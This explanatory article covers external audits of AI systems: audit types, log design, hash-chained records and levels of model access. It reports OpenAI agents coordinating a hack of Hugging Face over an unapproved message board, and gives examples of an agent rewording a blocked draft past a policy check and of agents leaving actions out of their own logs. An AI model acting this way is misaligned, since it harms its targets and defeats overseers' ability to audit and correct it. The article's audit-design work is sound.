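# Designing AI Systems for Intensive External Audit

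## What is an external AI audit?

An external AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people who are independent of both the developer that built the system and the deployer that puts it to use. The auditors compare what they find with criteria stated in advance, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own claims. Accountants have long audited company books this way, and AI auditing borrows much of its vocabulary from them.

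A case from the summer of 2026 illustrates the practical difficulties. AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as producing text) at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over a shared message board that nobody had approved. Three outside investigators then tried to work out what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and covered events from June 26 to July 13. It adds that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI, using an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI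 credits according to Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026), and they warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

The outsiders formed their own view, but they had only six days, had to work in the company's building and with the company's models, and could examine only the traces that had survived. They aimed to understand the behaviour, not to judge it against a standard, so this was an investigation rather than an audit, though audits face the same limits.

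### Audit, evaluation, impact assessment and certification

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter when a law requires one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model, system or organisation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a published figure for the computing power used in training. An audit may include both, but it differs because a qualified party works systematically from evidence to provide assurance, meaning confidence that someone who took no part in the work can justifiably share.

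Running a benchmark on a model is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone independent runs or checks it to decide whether the model meets a stated expectation. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that the assessment must aim, openly or implicitly, at accountability. It therefore excludes academic papers that study fairness in the abstract, with no real target or intended consequence.

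Unlike an external audit, an impact assessment has an open-ended output, typically a ranked and reasoned list of risks, and companies usually carry it out themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, because otherwise the people who rely on it don't know what to do next.

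Certification is the formal declaration that something meets a standard, and it is often based on an audit. The European Union's AI Act is an example. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a high-risk system needs a signed declaration of conformity and a CE label before it goes on the market. In certain cases, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a "notified body", must first examine the documentation and development procedures.

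### Who does the auditing

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine a system, working separately from the team that built it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal audits mostly on the grounds of access and timing. Internal auditors can look at training data and intermediate versions of a model, and they can stop a product before launch. Outsiders at that time could usually only query the finished product, after it had already affected people. The weakness of internal audits is credibility. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results and that the public does not regard the audits as independent.

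In a commissioned external audit, a company brings in an outside auditor, either by choice or because a law requires it. The company usually pays the auditor, so the arrangement needs financial rules. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final enrolled law, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

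In an uninvited external audit, journalists, academics or civil society groups choose a system and study it from outside, without needing anyone's permission. In the best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of color. Such auditors have no fee to lose, but they struggle to get information. Birhane and colleagues point out that they are also exposed to corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods.

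Researchers disagree about which auditors count as "external." Birhane and colleagues reserve the word for auditors with no contract, so they count an outside firm hired under the EU's Digital Services Act (a law on online platforms) as internal. Lam and colleagues instead require formal access to the system, and follow earlier work in saying that outside investigations without it are not conventionally audits. The first definition reflects a worry that payment will corrupt the auditor, and the second a worry that an auditor without access will know too little. Verma and colleagues call both groups external, which is more convenient, although hired and uninvited auditors tend to fail in different ways.

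### Model, system or organisation

An audit can examine a model, a deployed system or an organisation. A model is the trained network alone, while a deployed system also includes the filters, tools, data and users around it. An audit of an organisation examines how the company assesses risk, secures its models and decides what to release. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes the same distinction using the terms model, application and governance, and notes that the methods depend on what is being audited. Comparing inputs with outputs works for a model, but finding out who in a company knew what, and when, requires methods closer to journalism or ethnography.

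A good result on one object is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a hiring model ranks men and women equally well, but an employer applies it only to applicants with no gap in their employment history. The model would pass an audit, but the system could still discriminate. Brundage and colleagues call treating a part as the whole an abstraction error. They want audits of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to cover the whole organisation, partly because a model used only inside the company can still do harm.

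Birhane and colleagues describe a wider kind of audit, the "ecosystem" audit, which starts from the people around a system. One example is a study of child welfare algorithms based on workshops with front-line workers and affected families. These audits can find harms that no test of the model would have been designed to detect.

### From auditability to accountability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company's AI agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor would need to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Suppose the log shows the database query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent reworded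 it and tried again, or that a human approved the second attempt. From that log, the auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the rules or worked around one.

Auditability is the property missing here. A system has it if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

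where $s$ is the action in question, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ the finding (complied or violated), $r$ the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. If evidence for any one of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. In particular, a gap in the record can leave compliance undecidable, which is different from a finding that the agent did nothing wrong.

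Auditability differs from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which means making its workings understandable to people. Both help an auditor, but Verma and colleagues stress that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, provided that an independent party can use documents, data trails and logs to check it against a standard.

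Auditability is a property of a system, auditing is a process that uses it, and accountability is an outcome in which someone has to answer for what the system did and faces consequences if the answer is inadequate. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but their definition of accountability requires only that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. Their claim is less secure under the fuller definition above, since a law could make deployers pay for any damage their systems cause, whether or not anyone can reconstruct how it happened.

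The reverse inference fails on both readings that include consequences. A company can keep perfect logs that no outsider opens, or an auditor can find a violation in them and deliver a confidential report that changes nothing. Lam and colleagues say that most algorithm auditing efforts publish neither results nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Diakopoulos describes audits as producing information that someone else, such as a regulator, court or citizens' group, still has to understand and use. Birhane and colleagues reviewed what audits had led to and found that only a subset had produced the intended accountability.

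The company responsible for an AI-assisted decision may also not be the one that holds the evidence about it. A lender that uses an AI credit score to decline an applicant may have a legal duty to explain the decision while another company holds the technical records. Piernot describes this gap emerging under EU law in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* In the US, a Justice Department memorandum of December 3, 2026 directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can be used to reliably reconstruct what its AI did and what the people around it instructed and decided, according to Robinson (2026) in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The memorandum creates no new legal duty to keep such records.

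### What makes an audit intensive

Some audits consist only of a questionnaire and a document review. An intensive audit differs in how much the auditor is allowed to see, who chooses the tests, and whether the auditor comes back.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep but secure access to non-public material: model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Most outside assessments today use only public information and public products. Developers who grant more access do so through private contracts and have substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. The Illinois text would give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but it would also let the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to review materials on its premises.

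Researchers disagree about who should choose and run the tests. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should define their own metrics, because checking only what the company preselected lets the company decide what goes unexamined. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the company runs the tests and the auditor judges how well it ran them. This is cheaper, and they argue that it can also be more impartial, since an auditor who ran the tests is poorly placed to criticise them. Their argument looks strongest where the test is already settled, as with a legally defined bias ratio. There is no settled list of tests for a new frontier model, so choosing them is a large part of the work, and leaving that choice to the company defeats most of the audit's purpose.

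Audits also need to be repeated, because models, the software around them and users' habits all change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic deep reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, fresh reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An annual audit, which Illinois will require, suits governance much better than it suits the fastest-changing parts. Intensive audits take money and staff time, which is part of why Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, instead of one standard for everybody.

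### The stages of an audit

Audits differ a lot in method but tend to follow the same order. The outline below adapts the stages that Birhane and colleagues describe, but splits their single stage for gathering and judging evidence into two. It uses a hiring tool as an example.

1. **Find the possible harms.** The auditor identifies who could be hurt and how, from complaints, interviews or investigation. Here the worry is that the tool screens out women.
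2. **Fix the standard.** One candidate is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.
3. **Gather evidence.** Say the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women.
4. **Judge.** The ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. That is below 0.80, so the tool fails.
5. **Report.** The auditor tells whoever can act on the result: the company, a regulator, the public.

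The arithmetic is easy because the standard is precise. Lam and colleagues ask that every criterion allow an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from available evidence, and few expectations of frontier developers meet that test yet. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. In effect, the developer writes much of the standard, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework.

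The first stage also limits what the later stages can find. If nobody thought to ask about women returning from parental leave, the 0.70 above would not show what happens to them. An auditor working before deployment has to anticipate harms at this stage, while one working afterwards can examine what the system did to actual people, but by then it has already hurt some of them.

### From bias audits to frontier developers

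Auditors had to deal with opaque computer systems well before AI. Raji and colleagues write that when automated accounting arrived in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". After the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in the 1970s, companies built more internal controls into their accounting systems, which increased the need to audit the systems directly.

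AI auditing also began as auditing around the computer. ProPublica's work on COMPAS appeared in 2016, and another external audit found that commercial-style facial analysis made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Academics quickly took up the method, and Birhane and colleagues collected 341 papers on audits and auditing from 2018 to 2022. Legislators then began to require audits. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion.

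Early laws for frontier AI developers, in California and New York, required the largest companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which left the public relying on the companies' own accounts. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the Illinois Act as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first US state to mandate annual third-party audits of large frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits start in 2028.

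In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), California would be fixing its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The problem is more acute in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", because few standards or practices for auditing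 frontier AI are generally accepted yet.

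## What records must an AI system keep?

An auditor investigating a failure can examine only what the system recorded at the time. Record-keeping is therefore the first design choice that affects an audit, and a developer can't fully fix poor records later because analysis can't recover data the system never stored.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) argues that tracking everything is seldom feasible or sensible, and that developers should choose records that answer concrete audit questions. In one of its industrial cases, small health companies stored their users' data on a shared platform, and one audit question was whether the platform had checked users' consent when it collected the data. An auditor can answer that question if the platform stored the result of the consent check for each collection, but not from server logs that lack those results, however large the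 logs are.

### What to fix before use

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to sort loan applications. The system turns down an applicant in March, and the applicant complains in September, after the developer has updated the model twice. The auditor needs to rerun the decision on the system as it was in March. Once the rerun gives the original answer, the auditor can alter one input, such as the postcode, and see whether the decision changes.

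Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give a catalogue of what a developer should store to make this possible:

- the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with a version number for each change, and the settings of any retraining
- the training and test data, with their source, date and revision number, and a note of which data produced the version now in use
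- the exact versions of the software libraries
- the inputs and outputs of the live system
- the random seeds, if chance plays a part in the output

The seeds matter because a language model usually picks each next word at random from a set of likely ones. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed should give the same picks, but small differences in how chips round numbers sometimes change a word. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to check whether the seed is enough to reproduce the output and, if it isn't, to store the model's intermediate calculations or justify not doing so.

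Their catalogue first appeared in German in 2021, before deployers ran much of their business logic through prompts, the written instructions a language model receives along with the user's input. Changing one sentence of a prompt can alter decisions as much as retraining can, so prompts need version numbers too, as do the parts around the model. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented". To check it, an auditor has to compare the documented versions of the model, its tool descriptions and its controls, such as an approval step, with those in use when the agent ran. A current draft from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only the documentation of models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work.

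A deployer that rents a model over the internet can't store the weights, so it needs the developer to promise to keep old versions available. A cryptographic proof of which model produced an output might one day be an alternative.

Test results also need context. Zhao gives the example of a benchmark, co-written by Zhao, for tools that detect AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. It covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scores 0.601. The rules' scores range from 0.411 to 0.961 by source, and on the source where they do best, a rule that looks only at the order of the declarations scores 1.000. The overall score alone is therefore of almost no use to an auditor. A company should also keep the version tested, the result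 for each source and the score of a trivial baseline.

### Five properties of an agent's record

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone reviews them, whereas a loan decision has one input and one output. Nian and colleagues want an audit to give a five-part verdict, and each part depends on a different property of the record.

| Property | Part of the verdict | The auditor's question |
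|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The action, $s$ | What happened? |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, $c$ | What led up to it? |
| Policy checkability | The finding, $\nu$ | Is there enough here to decide whether it broke a rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | The responsible party, $r$ | Who or what was behind it? |
| Evidence integrity | The guarantee, $\sigma$ | Could someone have changed the record? |

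Two numbers measure action recoverability. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action, averaged across those actions. Suppose an agent makes ten relevant tool calls and the log lists all ten, but records only the tool's name, which is one of five fields an auditor would need. Coverage is 10/10 = 1 and fidelity is 1/5 = 0.2. A company could therefore truthfully advertise full coverage even though its log is nearly useless.

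Lifecycle coverage describes which phases of the work the log records, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Nian and colleagues count both the share of phases covered and the amount of activity in the gaps, because a log that covers 90% of phases might lack one step or a thousand. They leave open the problem of how to interpret a missing phase. If no approval phase appears, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody logged the approval, unless the system also marks where each phase starts and ends.

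The log should let an auditor establish responsibility by tracing each action from the component that performed it back to the person who started the process. Agents often delegate to other agents, which call third-party tools, and a typical log records only the last component in that chain.

A system counts as auditable if its scores pass thresholds chosen for each deployment. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds. This gap matters because an operator that chooses its own thresholds can pass by setting them low.

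Their most useful result concerns policy checkability. It covers "structural" rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a rule $\pi$ against a record $\mathcal{L}$ gives one of three answers: comply, violate or undecidable, written $\bot$. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that the rule needs. Then:

$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from every relevant entry, } \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

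The proof is that deciding the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$, and adding more entries without $f$ doesn't supply $f$. Nian and colleagues concede that this result isn't deep, but it matters in practice. If a developer leaves out the field that records who approved an action, the rules "payments need approval", "deletions need approval" and "external emails need approval" all become undecidable, however many events the log holds.

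### The email example, one gap at a time

Nian and colleagues' example of the email that disclosed too much shows how the properties work together. Suppose the full sequence went like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to write to someone outside the company.
2. The agent queries the customer database.
3. It drafts an email, and an automatic policy check blocks the draft.
4. It rewords the email and tries again.
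5. A person approves the second draft.
6. The agent sends it.

Now suppose that the log has exactly one gap.

| Missing from the log | What it blocks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The query's arguments and results (step 2) | The action | The auditor knows that the agent used the database but not whose data it took |
| The blocked draft and the retry (steps 3 and 4) | The context | A second attempt looks like a clean first one |
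| The approval (step 5) | The finding | "A person must approve external emails" is undecidable |
| The link to the employee's request (step 1) | Responsibility | The auditor can name the program that sent the email but not the person it acted for |
| Any protection against editing | Integrity | The other four answers hold only if nobody altered the log |

The recipient complained that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have, which is a judgement about meaning. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, and their example of a rule outside it is that an agent shouldn't disclose information that could identify a customer. Even a perfect log can therefore settle whether approval came before sending, but not whether the complaint is right. Somebody has to read the email to judge that, so the company must have kept the text.

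### Protecting the log from editing

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties the entries together. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text, and changing the text changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. A toy version shows how this works. Let $x_i$ be a number that stands for the text of entry $i$, and let its fingerprint be

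$$h_i = (3h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 101, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. Someone then changes the second entry from "blocked" to "allowed", which changes its number from 27 to 20.

| Entry | $x_i$ | Original $h_i$ | $h_i$ after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried customer record | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| First draft blocked | 27, then 20 | 69 | 62 |
| Second draft approved | 35 | 40 | 19 |
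| Email sent | 52 | 71 | 8 |

If the editor changes only the text, the auditor recomputes the second fingerprint, gets 62, finds 69 in the log and knows that something is wrong. But an editor who controls the whole log can also replace 69, 40 and 71 with 62, 19 and 8, and then the chain checks out perfectly. Only someone who had noted the 71 earlier could catch this. For that reason the company should regularly hand the latest fingerprint, called a checkpoint, to somebody outside its control. (Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The toy function is easy to fool.)

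A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key vouched for the entries, so a third party can check them without relying on the original system. But if the company being audited holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from then on and can't show that nobody edited it before.

### Is this practical?

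Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all from tools that they built themselves.

The first is a code scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. An automatic checker reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The argument is that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan measured security, and nobody tried to audit the six projects. The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier, and when the group ran a later version of the checker on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions.

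The second is about how much logging slows a system down. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools, checks each call against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The model itself typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers assembled and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is weak evidence of how well it would stop attackers who adapt. The timing result is more convincing, and it makes delay a weak excuse for not logging. Aegis records only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation.

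The third is about what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. Its agents slightly biased their choice of words according to a secret key, which left a statistical signature in the text. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key could assign 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. With all agent identifiers stripped out, that fell to between 21% and 24%, against at most about 4% for other methods, which is still too low to justify assigning blame. The method also works only if the developer built in the signature beforehand, and it can't restore a missing field or show whether an agent followed a rule.

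No one has yet combined these pieces in a complete audit of a deployed system. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done so, and that they looked only at open-source projects, though auditability arguably matters most in commercial deployments.

### Claims that records cannot settle

Companies usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that an auditor can't check such a claim until someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

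Zhao works through this claim using records invented for teaching. The checkable version is narrowed to cover only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. Three logs are relevant: the agent's own, the permission server's, and the log of the mail gateway that every external email passes through.

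The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but that doesn't show whether the emails sent in March were approved. All three logs agree on the first email, so it complied. For the second, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the permission server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching permission. This email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. For the third, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, so the verdict is undecidable and reporting a violation would be an error. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log shows four from the same account. The fourth may have been sent by the agent or by a person using the account.

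The fourth email illustrates a general limit, which Zhao proves by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the second, it sends the same two, plus a third without permission that it leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

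An auditor can never confirm a claim about *every* action from the company's own log alone. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they stay valid even if an action was never recorded. Likewise, if only the agent records approvals, the log would look the same even if no person had approved anything. Disproving a claim is much easier, because one authenticated email and a complete permission log are enough.

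Zhao also cites *Hearsay* (2026), an experiment by Dai and colleagues that fits the theory. They injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The proofs rest on assumptions that an external auditor should question. Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent logs are accurate and outside that party's control. In the worked case, the firm's own identity team and IT department supply those records, so the logs guard against a misbehaving agent or a careless product team but not against a dishonest firm. To catch a dishonest firm, the auditor would need a record the firm doesn't control, such as the log from the recipient's mail server. Logs also can't show whether the person who approved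 an email understood it.

### What the law and international guidance require

The main legal rule on logging is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a specific list of minimum records: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

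Article 19 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. In the loan example, the logs might already be gone if a complaint arrived after seven months.

None of these requirements apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, the date is now August 2, 2028. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator under its supervision to retain all data and documents the office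 considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting evidence, but only if the evidence was recorded in the first place.

Article 12's bigger weakness is that it doesn't specify which records a company would need to settle a given question. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, but in September 2026 the relevant international and European logging standards were still awaiting final approval. Zhao found a gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action an agent requested but leaves out details such as the recipient. By Nian and colleagues' result, every rule about who may receive an email would be undecidable from a log that met only this minimum.

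The records recommended for agents are more extensive. The companion volume to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, an international report on AI safety research, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The volume makes agent developers responsible for building logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected (though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour). Deployers are responsible for protecting the logs and setting up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

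Bengio and colleagues say that regulators are converging on requiring logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This seems to overstate the EU's requirements, since Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs but has no rule about tampering.

### What records cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If an agent makes 200 tool calls per task, each call leaves a 50-kilobyte record, and the company runs 1,000 tasks a day, the records take up 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes over six months. That fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing a large model's intermediate calculations for every output would take far more space, so it makes sense to try saving random seeds first.

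Privacy is a harder problem, because a log good enough to reconstruct the email example contains the customer's data, the employee's name and the text of the message. These people may not know that the log exists. Bengio and colleagues note that such logs also become targets for attackers. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that measures for auditability can conflict with data protection and security, and they want developers to document the conflict and weigh it openly. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, or storing hashes in place of content, but they admit that they haven't shown which of these methods keeps a log good enough for an audit.

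The mail gateway in Zhao's example stores only a hash (a fingerprint) of each attachment, so it never has to keep customers' documents. An auditor with a copy of the approved file can use the hash to prove that the agent sent exactly that file. But if the file is gone, nobody can tell from the hash whether it contained medical records. A reasonable compromise is to build the hash chain from these hashes and keep the content separately for a limited time. The company can then delete the content without breaking the chain, although auditors can no longer judge what the content meant once it is gone.

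*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. A log with 400 approvals in an hour would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each action, but it would also suggest that the person wasn't reading what they approved. Zhao prefers that people approve a limited batch of actions in one considered decision, partly because constant prompts may encourage them to trust the machine too readily.

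Waltersdorfer and colleagues recommend deciding what to log based on the audit questions, which keeps logs small and relevant. But the company usually picks the questions, and it won't record the fields needed to answer questions it never asks. Outsiders, including the people the system affects, therefore need a say in what it records before it goes into use, when adding a field is still easy.

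## How much access does an auditor need?

A log shows what a system has done, but an auditor usually also needs to know what it would do in cases that haven't come up yet, which requires working with the model itself. Auditors tend to ask for more access than developers want to give, and for years neither side had much evidence about how much each increase in access improves an audit.

### Four kinds of access

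Most of the vocabulary comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied it to AI and added a category, "outside-the-box" access. The table's example is an AI tool that screens job applicants.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Does the tool treat two CVs differently when only the name changes? |
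| Grey-box | Also sees some internal numbers, such as the probability behind each answer | The tool turned down both CVs, but was one of them a near miss? |
| White-box | Also sees all weights, activations and gradients, and can retrain the model | Does the model still work out an applicant's sex internally, although its decisions look fair? |
| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where did the problem come from, and did the developer know about it? |

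Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it turns an input into an output. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

Black-, grey- and white-box access give an auditor increasing access to the model itself. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers material such as the developer's internal test reports and training data. An auditor can have every weight but no test reports, or every report but no way to run the model. Training data can show how careful the developer was, but not how the finished model behaves. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues explain in *Auditing AI* that the same data can produce a discriminatory hiring model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it.

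The borders between access levels are a little arbitrary. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box unless the auditor can also change what the training optimises for. With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights.

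### Why black-box access might not be enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, publicly known outside audits of the leading models had involved only black-box access and a few summary documents. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

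The main argument against this position is that a model has too many possible inputs to test. Suppose it misbehaves on a fraction $q$ of the inputs that an auditor might send. The chance that $N$ random queries all miss the problem is $(1-q)^N$. If $q$ is one in a million, 100,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, and the auditor needs roughly 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In practice, auditors choose their queries, so the result depends on how well they guess where to look. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time came from running this calculation on an open model and then trying the resulting inputs on the closed one.

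Queries are also poor evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor may worry that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, and so answers conservatives and liberals differently. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which this didn't happen. A white-box auditor can also test whether the user's politics can be decoded from the model's activations. If they can't, the model has little basis for treating the two groups differently. This is better evidence but not proof, because a better decoding method might still find the information.

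Fine-tuning also lets auditors test whether abilities the developer tried to remove can be restored. Several research groups have restored such abilities with a small number of training examples, which matters if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights. Outside-the-box access can expose problems at their source. Because some widely used training datasets were open, researchers were able to find hateful and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked.

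Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum and think it is more than enough in many cases. It lets auditors test the actual system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They compare it to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting every component. Their position overlaps with that of Casper and colleagues, who agree that queries are useful. Cen and Alur also ask in which contexts an auditor needs more, which is partly an empirical question.

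### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to answer this question by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Sarah Cen also co-wrote both works that defend black-box access.) They start from the premise that an auditor can run short of queries and computing power as well as access, and that more of one might make up for less of another.

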